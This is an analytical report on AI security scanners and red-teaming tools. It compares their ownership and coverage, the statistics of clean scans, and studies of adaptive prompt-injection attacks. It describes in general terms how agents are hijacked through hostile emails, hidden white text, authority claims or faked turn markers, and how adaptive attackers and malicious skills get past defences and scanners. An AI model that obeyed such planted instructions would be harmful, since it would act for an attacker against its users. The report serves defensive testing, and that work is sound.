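Tenable and Semgrep both gained leverage by controlling the supply of checks and rules. The equivalent for an AI scanner is its attacks, which may lose their value faster once they are public. A company could take advantage of this without changing a licence, by leaving the engine open, keeping new attacks on its servers and letting the free collection become outdated. 0DIN's early access for customers is similar to Tenable's seven-day delay, and Promptfoo already generates many of its attacks on its servers.

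A determined group could still fork garak and keep its existing probes. 0DIN would have an obvious motive, because its scanner depends on garak. ClawHub might have a similar reason to maintain a fork of SkillSpector, which it runs on the skills in its registry. A fork of a tool that no other business relies on would need volunteers, and it might be years before a company supported it the way Greenbone supports OpenVAS.

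### What small teams gain

For a small company, the free tools are a good deal at the start. Enkrypt AI's two paid plans with published prices cost $1,788 and $17,988 a year. The other five commercial platforms in the index publish no prices, so a buyer usually has to talk to a salesperson. In the experiment by Erez and colleagues, a garak scan with better evaluators cost about $20 in model calls. The shop's engineers could run one this week without asking anyone's permission, and might learn that the agent gives out addresses.

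The larger cost is their time. Someone has to install the scanner, connect it to the agent, work out which failures are real and do it all again after the next update. Two days of an engineer's work can easily cost more than several months of the cheaper Enkrypt plan. A free scanner doesn't save that money, though a paid one might not save all of it.

Choosing among so many tools takes time too. Cisco, NVIDIA, Tencent and Snyk all inspect skills, and at least half a dozen free tools send jailbreaks. Some of this overlap is useful, since the scanners on ClawHub found different problems and a second scan is worth having when the first is unreliable. But each project's developers also write their own connections to the same models and collect many of the same old prompts. 0DIN avoided some of this work by building on garak.

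Some of that effort would be better spent on labelled replies, which anyone could use to measure evaluators. Vendors have little incentive to pay for them, because a public set of labelled replies helps every competitor equally and may show that the vendor's own tool performs badly. Adding new attacks, by contrast, increases the number a vendor can advertise for its scanner. Exceptions include Tencent's work on SkillTrustBench and NVIDIA's on the ClawHub study.

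Users' attention is much more concentrated than the number of products suggests. On 9 November 2026 the ten open-source red-teaming tools in the index had about 65,300 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Promptfoo, garak, AI-Infra-Guard and PyRIT, which all belong to large technology companies, had three quarters of those stars. Stars are a poor measure of real use, but each of these four projects had also received new code within the previous four days.

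Some of the other projects had no recent updates. FuzzyAI, which tests models for jailbreaks, had not changed since February, and promptmap, which tests a single application for prompt injection, had not changed since December 2025. Of the five open-source guardrails, LLM Guard had been archived and Vigil had received no new code since January 2024.

An abandoned scanner still runs, but unlike an abandoned word processor, it becomes less useful over time. It sends attacks that newer models have learned to refuse, so its results may well improve every year while the application gets no safer. The shop can limit its dependence on any one project by keeping its own tests, such as attempts to get a refund above $50, in a plain file with the expected outcome beside each one. No vendor would have written these attacks for the shop, and another scanner could send them with little extra work.

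## How to judge a scanner's independence

A company can own a scanner, sell related products and still publish honest results. "Independent" is too vague to check, but outsiders can at least partly answer six narrower questions:

1. Who owns the tool, and what else does the owner sell? Company announcements and product pages usually settle this.
2. Who can change it? The licence determines whether outsiders may publish their own version. The commit history, a public record of changes to the code, shows whose changes the owner accepts.
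3. Who chose the attacks and the evaluator? The documentation names the defaults, and the code shows whether users can replace them.
4. Where does the test data go? The documentation gives the owner's account, and a recording of network traffic shows what actually leaves the machine.
5. What does the free version leave out? Comparing it with the documentation for the paid product gives most of the answer.
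6. Who measured its accuracy? Published tests usually name the employers of the people who ran them.

A scanner's open-source code shows what the program sends to the vendor's server, but not which model handles the request, how long the company keeps the data, or who at the company can read it. The code also doesn't show whether the vendor trained its own models on the attacks in the scanner.

### The tools side by side

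Cisco's and NVIDIA's skill scanners have separate rows here because the answers differ.

| Tool | Who controls it, and licence | What else the owner sells | Who chooses attacks or rules, and the evaluator | Where test data goes | What the free version lacks | Who has tested its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA, Apache 2.0 | Chips | Probe writers set defaults; users can change them | The target and any hosted models used in the scan | Nothing known | NVIDIA; Fujitsu researchers |
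| PyRIT | Microsoft, MIT | Cloud services and AI models | Mostly the user | The target and the models the user picks | Microsoft's attacking model and its tests of agents' tool use | Fujitsu researchers, on a 2024 version |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI, MIT | AI models and managed red teaming | Promptfoo by default | Promptfoo's servers or OpenAI by default | Private use of server-only attacks | No well-known public study |
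| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent, Apache 2.0 | Cloud services and AI models | Tencent writes the instructions; the user picks the model | The chosen model's host | Extra features in the Pro version | Tencent; outside researchers, on a 2025 version |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Cisco, Apache 2.0 | Network and security products | Cisco writes the rules; the user sets the policy | Nowhere by default; optional services receive text or files | Cisco's cloud analysis | Several outside groups |
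| NVIDIA SkillSpector | NVIDIA, Apache 2.0 | Chips | NVIDIA writes the rules; a language model is optional | A public database of flaws and any hosted model used | Nothing known | NVIDIA with the ClawHub registry; outside groups |
| 0DIN's scanner | Mozilla, Apache 2.0 | A hosted version with early attacks | 0DIN and garak | 0DIN's servers if hosted | The newest attacks | Only indirectly, through tests of garak |

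These tools differ little in their licences. Vendors mostly hold back things that change often or run on their own servers, such as new attacks and the models that generate them. A scanner can be fairly independent and still miss a lot. Cisco's does well on data and outside testing as measures of independence, but it caught only 6.5% of malicious skills in one outside test.

### Where Snyk's Agent Scan sends data

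Agent Scan, which began as Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan, has an open licence but depends on a company's servers. TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan* reproduces the documentation for version 0.6 and later. If an engineer at the online shop ran it, the scan would go roughly like this:

1. The program searches the engineer's computer for agents and their configuration files, where it finds the returns skill and the courier's MCP server.
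2. It asks permission to contact the server, then collects the descriptions of its tools. If the server runs on the same computer, the program has to start it, so a malicious server could do harm during the scan. Snyk recommends using a sandbox for servers the user doesn't trust.
3. It runs some checks locally and removes secrets from the text.
4. It sends Snyk the server's configuration, the tool names and descriptions, the skill's content and details of the agent application.
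5. It reports the risks it has found, with scores.

Snyk's earlier documentation did not list server configurations among the data it receives. Either the program now sends more data or the documentation is now more complete. Snyk states that it does not store or log the contents or results of tool calls, so a scan should not give Snyk a record of the shop's deliveries. But if a skill explains how staff spot fraudulent returns, Snyk would receive that explanation, because it contains no password to remove.

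The full analysis requires a Snyk account. Gearscope's *Snyk Agent Scan* (2026), a hands-on review of version 0.5.4, found that the scan command stopped without an account token, and found no way to run the full analysis locally. The "inspect" command still worked, but it only lists components without looking for threats. The free plan also limits the number of tests per month, according to Real Python's *Snyk AI*.

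MCP-Scan had a `--local-only` setting that, according to Invariant Labs' *Scanning with mcp-scan scan*, avoided the company's service but gave less accurate results. It required an OpenAI key, so the tool descriptions presumably went to OpenAI instead. A user, niranjan4r, later reported in *--local-only flag not supported for scan command (contradicts documentation)* that the program no longer accepted the setting. Outsiders have also lost influence over the code. Invariant Labs welcomed contributions in *Introducing MCP-Scan*, whereas Snyk accepts bug reports and suggestions but no outside code.

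An engineer can check much of this without trusting the documentation. The program's `--analysis-url` setting controls where it sends data for analysis. The engineer could write a fake skill containing an unusual phrase and an invented password, direct the analysis to their own server, and read what arrives. The data should include the phrase but not the password. Running the scan again through a proxy that records all traffic would reveal any other connections.

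Neither run would show what Snyk does with the data. Snyk discloses that its paid platform, Evo, uses models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to process server configurations and skill files. The free scanner may use different models. Evo avoids the danger in the second step for servers on the user's own computer. According to Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*, it looks them up in a catalogue instead of starting them, but servers missing from the catalogue get no risk assessment.

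Snyk's rules could also make Agent Scan harder for outsiders to test. The company's general terms of service (Snyk (2026)) apply to free users and prohibit benchmarking and any use by competitors. Agent Scan has its own terms, so those bans may not cover it. But according to the tool's documentation, Snyk treats large-scale scanning through the standard service as abuse and will block the account. Researchers would probably need Snyk's permission to run Agent Scan on all 67,453 skills in the ClawHub study, whereas they could run Cisco's default analysers on the same skills without anyone's permission.

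### Who tests the testers

The two main studies of garak come from Fujitsu, which has its own scanner. Brokman and colleagues published their comparison of four free tools in October 2024. On 12 December, Fujitsu announced a scanner that covered more than 3,500 vulnerabilities, according to JCN Newswire (2024).

Some of the same people worked on the studies and the product. Omer Hofman, an author of both garak studies, and Oren Rachmil, an author of the first, appear among the developers in Fujitsu's *Next-generation security through AI agent collaboration* (2025). Hofman claims "industry-leading coverage" for the company's scanner, with more than 7,000 malicious prompts. By March 2026, the month of the second study, Fujitsu was promoting the scanner to executives in *Why AI Security is the New C-Suite Mandate* (2026), citing over 9,000 "known vulnerabilities". The earlier figure counted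 prompts, so these are probably attack prompts too, rather than separate flaws.

Fujitsu sells a product that competes with the tool Erez and colleagues criticise, so it stands to gain if customers lose confidence in free scanners. The researchers give their affiliation at the top of the paper, but their limitations section does not mention the product. The section should mention it, because readers would not guess from the affiliation alone that Fujitsu has a competing product.

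The interest could have influenced which scanners the researchers tested, what they counted as a successful attack, and how one of them labelled the 200 replies used to check the referee. They also left Fujitsu's scanner out of both studies, so the results don't show whether its evaluators are better than garak's.

But the results do not read like an attack on a competitor. Erez and colleagues report four categories in which garak's evaluators outperform the language model, and explain how to fix most of the others for less than two dollars a scan. Anyone who follows that advice has less reason to buy Fujitsu's product. NVIDIA's own documentation also supports the criticism of the malware evaluator.

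A simple calculation shows how much a conflict of interest should matter. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the study = odds before × P(report | flaw is real) / P(report | flaw is not real)

A competitor's report of a serious flaw is weaker evidence than a disinterested team's, but it is still evidence. In this example, which uses invented figures, the odds that the flaw is real are even beforehand. A disinterested team would report the flaw 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not, so its report multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the probability to 89%. A competitor might report it 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not, so its report multiplies the odds by only 3 and raises the probability to 75%. If a disinterested team then repeated the competitor's work and got the same result, the odds would rise to 24 to 1, a probability of 96%.

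The second garak study cannot independently confirm the first, because Hofman and Roman Vainshtein co-wrote both. A proper replication would be cheap. Erez and colleagues give the garak version, the random seeds and the referee's instructions. Repeating all nine scans at about $20 each would cost roughly $180, plus the referee's fees. Paying several people with no ties to NVIDIA or Fujitsu to label replies would cost more. They should judge garak's default evaluators directly, which the original study did not do.

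NVIDIA has a more direct interest in *ClawHub Security Signals*, which assesses NVIDIA's own SkillSpector. Four of the six authors work at NVIDIA, and the other two are at the OpenClaw Foundation, whose registry supplied the skills and the verdicts. An OpenAI model produced nearly all of those verdicts.

The study's least flattering result, that SkillSpector flagged only 14 of 206 malicious skills, is also one of its most believable, because NVIDIA had no obvious reason to exaggerate how rarely its own scanner flagged them. The study's interpretation deserves more suspicion. It says the scanners' disagreement "does not reflect deficiencies in the scanners themselves", because each tool looks for different risks. That is partly true, but it is also the explanation a scanner's owner would prefer, and measuring disagreement cannot rule out that the scanners are also bad at detecting the risks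 they look for.

Outsiders can already check some of this by using the public data and analysis scripts to recalculate every overlap between the scanners. Rerunning the scanners may give different results, because the public files have private material removed. The study says that people have independently confirmed some of the skills as malicious, but it does not release their labels. Publishing them would let other researchers compare SkillSpector with human judgement on malicious skills, instead of relying on another company's model.

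### Two scanners with one engine

Running two scanners helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 30% of successful attacks. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 9% of those attacks (0.3 × 0.3). If they use the same evaluator on the same replies, they will miss the same 30%, and the second scan will add nothing.

0DIN's scanner runs on garak, so a clean report from each is closer to one independent result than two, although 0DIN's exclusive attacks may still find problems that garak misses. PyRIT is a separate program, but one of its tests uses garak's encoding data. Commercial scanners may also overlap with the free ones. Fujitsu's *LLM Vulnerability Scanner and Guardrails* advertises a combination of proprietary technology and open-source software but doesn't name the open-source software.

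The same problem arises when different scanners rely on one language model. If the shop used GPT-5.5 as the judge in both PyRIT and AI-Infra-Guard, a persuasive note that caused a wrong verdict in one tool might well cause one in the other. To get an independent check, the engineers should change both the attacks and the evaluator, and have a person read some of the replies.

### Tools from public bodies and universities

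Some free testing tools come from organisations that don't sell AI or security products. One is Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for building evaluations of models and agents. The user supplies the test cases, the procedure and the scoring method. The Agent Security Index lists an Inspect release on 7 November 2026, so the institute is still maintaining the framework.

A team that writes its own tests could use Inspect for much of what PyRIT does. With some extra code, the shop could also use Inspect to have a different model judge the replies garak has logged. But Inspect would not come with the shop's refund rules or a set of attacks on them, and a team that chose a commercial model as the judge would still depend on that model's developer.

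AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, tests whether instructions hidden in emails, documents and other data can hijack an agent. It provides simulated applications, such as a bank and an office workspace, and uses code to check whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. This avoids the main weakness of garak's Agent Breaker, which checks only the agent's reply. However, the shop would have to recreate its refund and email tools in AgentDojo, and a good result would apply only to that copy. AgentDojo's latest release was in October 2025, so its standard attacks may be out of date.

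University tools can have commercial connections too. Several of the researchers who created AgentDojo also worked at Invariant Labs, which Snyk later bought. A buyer who uses AgentDojo to assess a Snyk product should know about this link, though it is no reason to distrust the benchmark, whose checks anyone can read.

Dioptra, from NIST, is a platform for running controlled experiments on how attacks and defences affect AI models. A research team could use it to compare defences under the same conditions and keep a record of each run. It is less useful to a few engineers who need to test a chatbot within days.

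None of the three can replace a skill or MCP scanner, so the shop would still need a vendor's tool or a careful human reader to check the downloaded returns skill. Public tools are most useful for checking a vendor's claims about attacks on a running model.

### Criteria for tools and testers

Buying guides tend to concentrate on features. The Agent Security Index recommends five checks for a red-teaming tool:

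- whether it can attack the real application
- whether it covers indirect prompt injection
- whether it can hold a conversation over several turns
- whether its results map to a framework that auditors know
- whether it can run on every release

These are sensible, but a tool could pass all five even if its evaluator is usually wrong and its owner sells the model under test. OWASP also publishes criteria for choosing AI red-teaming providers and tools. They can help a buyer ask better questions, but they do not certify any scanner.

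The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. It requires security testing before release and recommends independent testers with relevant skills. This recommendation applies to the people who test an application, not to who owns the scanner. If a shop's engineers test their own agent with a university's tool, the testers are not independent, though the tool may be. An outside specialist who uses garak is independent but relies on a vendor's scanner, and can compensate by reading the agent's replies.

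A listing in an official catalogue is not evidence of quality either. The OECD's *LLM Vulnerability scanner and guardrails* lists Fujitsu's scanner in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and repeats the company's figure of 7,700 vulnerabilities, but the OECD says it has not vetted or endorsed the tools in the catalogue.

Brokman and colleagues proposed a minimum accuracy for each type of attack. This would fill the largest gap in these criteria, even though the proposal came from a company that sells a scanner. Until a standards body adopts something similar, a buyer can ask the vendor for the evaluator's recall and false positive rate, the labelled replies behind those figures, and written permission to publish the buyer's own test results.

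## How much assurance a clean scan gives

If the online shop's engineers scan their agent and the report shows no successful attacks, the agent may be robust. But the report would look the same if the scanner never tested for a weakness the agent has, if its attacks were too weak to exploit that weakness, or if an attack worked and the evaluator missed it.

Each problem needs its own remedy. Better prompts won't help if the danger is in a skill that the scanner never opens, and a better evaluator won't help if the agent refused every attack because the prompts were three years old. The problems also compound. For a weakness that really exists,

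chance of finding it = P(scan tests for it) × P(an attack works) × P(evaluator notices)

Suppose these probabilities are 80%, 70% and 90% (invented figures). Although each is fairly high, their product is about 50%, so the scan would miss about half of such weaknesses.

### What each tool leaves untested

The table below compares the six scanners from the case studies against the shop's list of threats. It has nine rows because the original list of eight left out known flaws in the software that runs the shop's own model. "Yes" means the tool has a ready-made test for the threat. "Partly" means that it tests only some forms of the threat, or that the engineers must do extra work.

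| Threat | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo | AI-Infra-Guard | Cisco Skill Scanner | NVIDIA SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested |
| Indirect injection | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Untested | Untested |
| Jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested |
| Data leakage | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Untested | Untested |
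| Tool misuse | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Untested | Untested |
| Malicious skill | Untested | Untested | Untested | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious MCP server | Untested | Untested | Untested | Yes | Untested | Untested |
| Unsafe model file | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Flaws in the model server | Untested | Untested | Untested | Yes | Untested | Untested |

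The table covers one kind of scan per tool, with the tool either connected to the agent's chat service or pointed at the part it inspects. It leaves out companion products such as Cisco's MCP Scanner.

garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo leave the same four rows untested. Running all three would send more kinds of attack to the agent, but it would not close those gaps. AI-Infra-Guard closes three of them. For the model file, the shop would need another tool, such as PickleScan.

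The row for indirect injection deserves the most attention because the shop's agent reads email from strangers. Promptfoo can write poisoned documents, and garak can send a document with hidden instructions as a prompt, but the engineers still have to put a hostile email in the agent's inbox.

A "yes" in the table means only that the scanner has a test, which may work poorly. Cisco's scanner has a "yes" for malicious skills, but it caught only 6.5% of them in one study.

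### Why probe counts and OWASP labels do not measure coverage

garak's 190 or more probes leave four of the nine rows empty, and a hundred more jailbreaks would not fill them. An OWASP label is no better as a measure, because a vendor can tick "prompt injection" with one test in the chat window and never send the agent an email. Derczynski and colleagues also show that grouping the same garak results by a different taxonomy changes the top-level picture, so they advise choosing one that fits the application.

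Coverage can be narrow even within one row. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a taxonomy of 34 prompt injection techniques, sorted by how the attacker builds the text, such as by faking a system message or inventing an emergency. The researchers ran several automated attackers on AgentDojo, the ETH Zurich benchmark, against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. CtH, an attacker trained to succeed as often as possible, broke 84% of the scenarios. The researchers' own attacker, designed for variety, broke 43% with the same computing power. But CtH succeeded with only 21 techniques, and more than 99% of its successes involved a claim of authority. The varied attacker succeeded with 31 techniques, including an instruction written entirely in French.

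Damianakis and Psounis built their attacker around the same taxonomy they used to score it, which gives it an advantage. It still succeeded with more techniques than its rivals when they compared equal numbers of successful attacks, but a rival matched or beat it on a measure of variety that did not use the taxonomy.

The variety of attacks in a scan matters because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker focused on imitating the markers that separate turns of a conversation.

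### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose the scan made 300 attempts and none succeeded. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If the true success rate were above 1%, a scan of 300 attempts would come back clean less than one time in 20. Statisticians call that 1% the 95% upper bound, which is roughly 3/n for n clean attempts. The true rate could be anywhere below the bound, including zero.

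The calculation so far assumes that the evaluator recognises every successful attack. In the worst case that Brokman and colleagues found, garak's evaluators missed 37% of successful attacks and recognised 63%. The 1.0% bound then applies only to recognised successes, and the bound on all successes rises to 1.0%/0.63, or about 1.6%.

Even 1% is a lot if the attacker can keep trying. Someone who makes 200 independent attempts at that rate succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The next table shows how the figures change with the size of the scan:

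| Clean attempts | Bound with a perfect evaluator | Bound if it misses 37% of successes | Chance of a success in 200 attempts at the higher bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 9% |

The most important assumption is that the test prompts resemble the attacker's. If ten thousand DAN jailbreak prompts all fail, that result puts no upper bound on how often an email with instructions hidden in white text would succeed.

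The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. By default, garak sends each prompt five times, so 300 attempts may contain only 60 different prompts. If all five replies to a prompt always had the same outcome, the scan would provide only as much evidence as 60 attempts, and the bound would be 4.9% even with a perfect evaluator.

Real attackers' attempts are not independent either. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on a system with a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At that rate, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 86% of the time, but 200 attempts did so only 78.6% of the time, probably because nearly every attempt failed in some scenarios. The 87% in the shop's example could therefore be too high for an attacker who repeats similar attacks, or too low for one who learns from each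 failure.

The same calculation applies to published results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 2.3%. That is a very good result, but it is compatible with attacks succeeding in one scenario out of 50. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

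### Correcting for a known evaluator error

When a scan does report successes, the engineers can correct the rate if they know how often the evaluator is wrong. They need its recall and its specificity, the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failures. Specificity equals one minus the false positive rate. Then

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

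Take the shop's first scan, in which the evaluator marked 30 of 200 attempts as successes, or 15%. With a recall of 63% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate is

(0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.63 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.58 ≈ 17%

About 34 attacks actually succeeded. The evaluator caught 22 and missed about 13, but it also raised eight false alarms, which partly offset the misses in the reported total. (The counts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) With only 200 attempts, the corrected rate could range from about 10% to 27% by chance alone.

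The formula fails if recall and specificity add up to about one, because the evaluator is then no better than guessing. The formula can also give a negative rate. An observed rate of 3% with a specificity of 95% gives −3%, which usually means that false alarms could explain all the flags.

A report with no flags can be a warning sign. An evaluator with 95% specificity should raise about 15 false alarms in 300 failed attacks. If it raises none, either its specificity is much higher than the engineers thought or it is not working.

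Erez and colleagues measured 72% accuracy for garak's default evaluators, but that figure does not show how many of the errors were successful attacks that the evaluators missed. The shop therefore has to measure recall and specificity separately on its own replies.

### Attackers who adapt

Several recent studies measure how much better attackers do when they adapt to the target instead of using fixed prompts.

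In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to beat it, using plenty of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported success rates near zero. One defence repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. Fixed attacks got past this defence and a similar one as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search got past them more than 95% of the time.

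Those attackers had far more resources than a fraudster who wants a $50 refund. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that needs fewer resources. A language model revised each attack over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. A filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% got through after the revisions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose only from zero to 4.6%.

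The gap between fixed and adaptive attack success rates varies too much for engineers to multiply a scan result by a standard factor. Against Qwen3.6-35B, Damianakis and Psounis succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios with one fixed injection and in 24% to 84% with adaptive attackers. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the fixed injection succeeded in four of 97 scenarios and the best adaptive attacker in six, a difference that could be due to chance. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50% against defences that had done well on fixed attacks, but those rates come from 40 cases selected for being vulnerable.

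The attackers in these studies also have advantages that an outsider may lack. In Damianakis and Psounis's study, they knew the user's task, could see the agent's tool calls, and could fail hundreds of times without anyone blocking their account.

The risk also depends on what the user asks for. Ma and colleagues found that adapted attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2% of the time when the agent had to work out what to do from the content it read, as with "do everything on my to-do list". An employee who tells the shop's agent to deal with the morning's emails is giving it the second, riskier kind of task.

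Some protections held up much better. Ma and colleagues tested four systems that restrict an agent's actions or the data it may act on. The adapted attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time on every type of task against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, although DRIFT made the agent noticeably worse at its ordinary work. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but usually harmed ordinary work the most. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a program that checked replies before the user saw them let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. For the shop, a $50 limit is safer in the payment system than in the system prompt, whatever the scan reports.

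A clean result from an adaptive test can also mislead. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence with an attacker that learns from its successes. Against most of the models tested, the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper concludes that a failed run like this "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". The shop's engineers could check for this by aiming their attacking model at a deliberately weak copy of the agent. If it fails there too, it is too weak to test the real agent.

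### Has an application passed a scan and then failed?

There appears to be no public, well-documented case of a deployed application that passed a scan by one of these tools and was later successfully attacked. That is weak evidence that such cases don't occur, because companies rarely publish scan results and incident reports seldom mention them.

The closest cases come from tests. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues examined had mostly done well in their developers' own evaluations, and Trail of Bits got malicious skills past several scanners. Tests of Claude Opus 4.6 also show that a clean result can carry over badly to a new setting. According to VentureBeat, the attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on its success rate. On the system with a graphical interface, the success rate for a single attempt was roughly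 12 times that bound.

### Checking the scanner

The shop can measure much of this itself, on a test copy of the agent with invented customers and no access to real money:

1. Plant known weaknesses. The engineers could put a fake password in the system prompt, remove the refund limit, add white text to an email and install a harmless skill that copies order data to a test server. They then scan the copy and find out why the scanner missed whatever it missed. If it finds seven of ten weaknesses, its true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The result will also be somewhat flattering, because the engineers can plant only weaknesses they have thought of.

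2. Label replies by hand. Missed successes are among the replies that the evaluator marked as failed attacks, so people should read those as well as the flagged ones, without seeing the verdicts. At 20 seconds each, 300 replies take less than two hours. If the readers make no mistakes and find no successes, the bound for the shop's scan falls from 1.6% back to 1.0%. The scan of the weakened copy should supply enough real successes to measure recall. If the evaluator recognises 19 of 30, its recall is 63%, with a plausible range of about 45% to 78%.

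3. Add a second evaluator of a different type, and read every reply on which the two disagree. Where both often disagree with the human labels, Erez and colleagues suggest that the definition of success may be unclear and the probe may need rewriting. High agreement is not enough. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, found that pairs of language-model judges agreed on 80–87% of verdicts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was slightly below zero. At least 90% of the verdicts were the same, so the judges would have agreed about as often by chance. A clean scan has the same problem. If each evaluator flags three of 300 replies and they have none in common, they agree 98% of the time without agreeing on a single success.

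4. Repeat the scan, especially if a language model writes the attacks. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. The server ran ordinary software, not a chatbot. The weakest model broke into all three services in 25 runs and the strongest in 85. With the weakest, it would take 11 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one full success. The engineers should also check the logs for errors. An overloaded service cut short 39 of the runs with Claude, and an early draft of Erdem's study mistook the errors for refusals.

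5. Scan again after any change to the model, system prompt, tools, skills or connected services. Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in the restricted coding environment. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded in a coding environment before safeguards. The two tests may have used attackers of different strength, so the newer model isn't necessarily weaker, but a team that upgraded could not have relied on the old result.

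A small team with time for only one of these steps should read the replies. Reading them requires no extra software and often shows when the prompts are out of date or unrelated to the shop.

### Wording the result

A security report might contain this sentence:

> We scanned the customer-service agent with more than 190 probes covering the OWASP Top 10 and confirmed that it is secure.

An accurate version for the shop's scan would be:

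> On 3 December, garak 0.18.0 sent 300 different jailbreaks and direct prompt injections to the current version of the agent, and garak's evaluators flagged none as successful. If the evaluators miss 37% of successful attacks, similar attacks could still work up to about 1.6% of the time. We did not test emails, tools, skills, the MCP server or model files.

The second version is less satisfying to read, but a manager can use it to decide which tests to pay for next, and an engineer can use it to repeat the scan after an update and compare the results. If nobody has measured the evaluator, the report should state that instead of citing the 37% figure, which comes from 2024 versions of the software.

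### When an imperfect scan beats none

People usually defend free scanners by saying that some testing is better than none, which is right when the scan finds something. A person who sees the agent send a customer's address to a stranger can fix the problem without knowing how much the scanner covers. Repeated scans can also catch an update that breaks a working protection.

A clean result helps only if people do not overreact to it. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw that would cost the shop $20,000. A scan costs $500 in staff time and finds half of such flaws, which the engineers then fix. The scan would come back clean in 75% of cases, made up of the 50% with no flaw and the 25% in which it misses one. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 33% (25/75).

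Now suppose that an employee approves every large refund, and that without this check the flaw would cost $60,000. These figures are invented:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No scan, keep the approvals | $10,000 |
| Scan, keep the approvals | $5,500 |
| Scan, drop the approvals if the result is clean | $15,500 |

The scan nearly halves the expected cost if the shop keeps its approvals. If a clean result persuades the manager to drop them, the shop would have been better off without the scan, unless the approvals cost more than about $7,300 in staff time. (The table leaves that cost out, and the shop would still pay it in the 25% of cases where the scan finds the flaw.)
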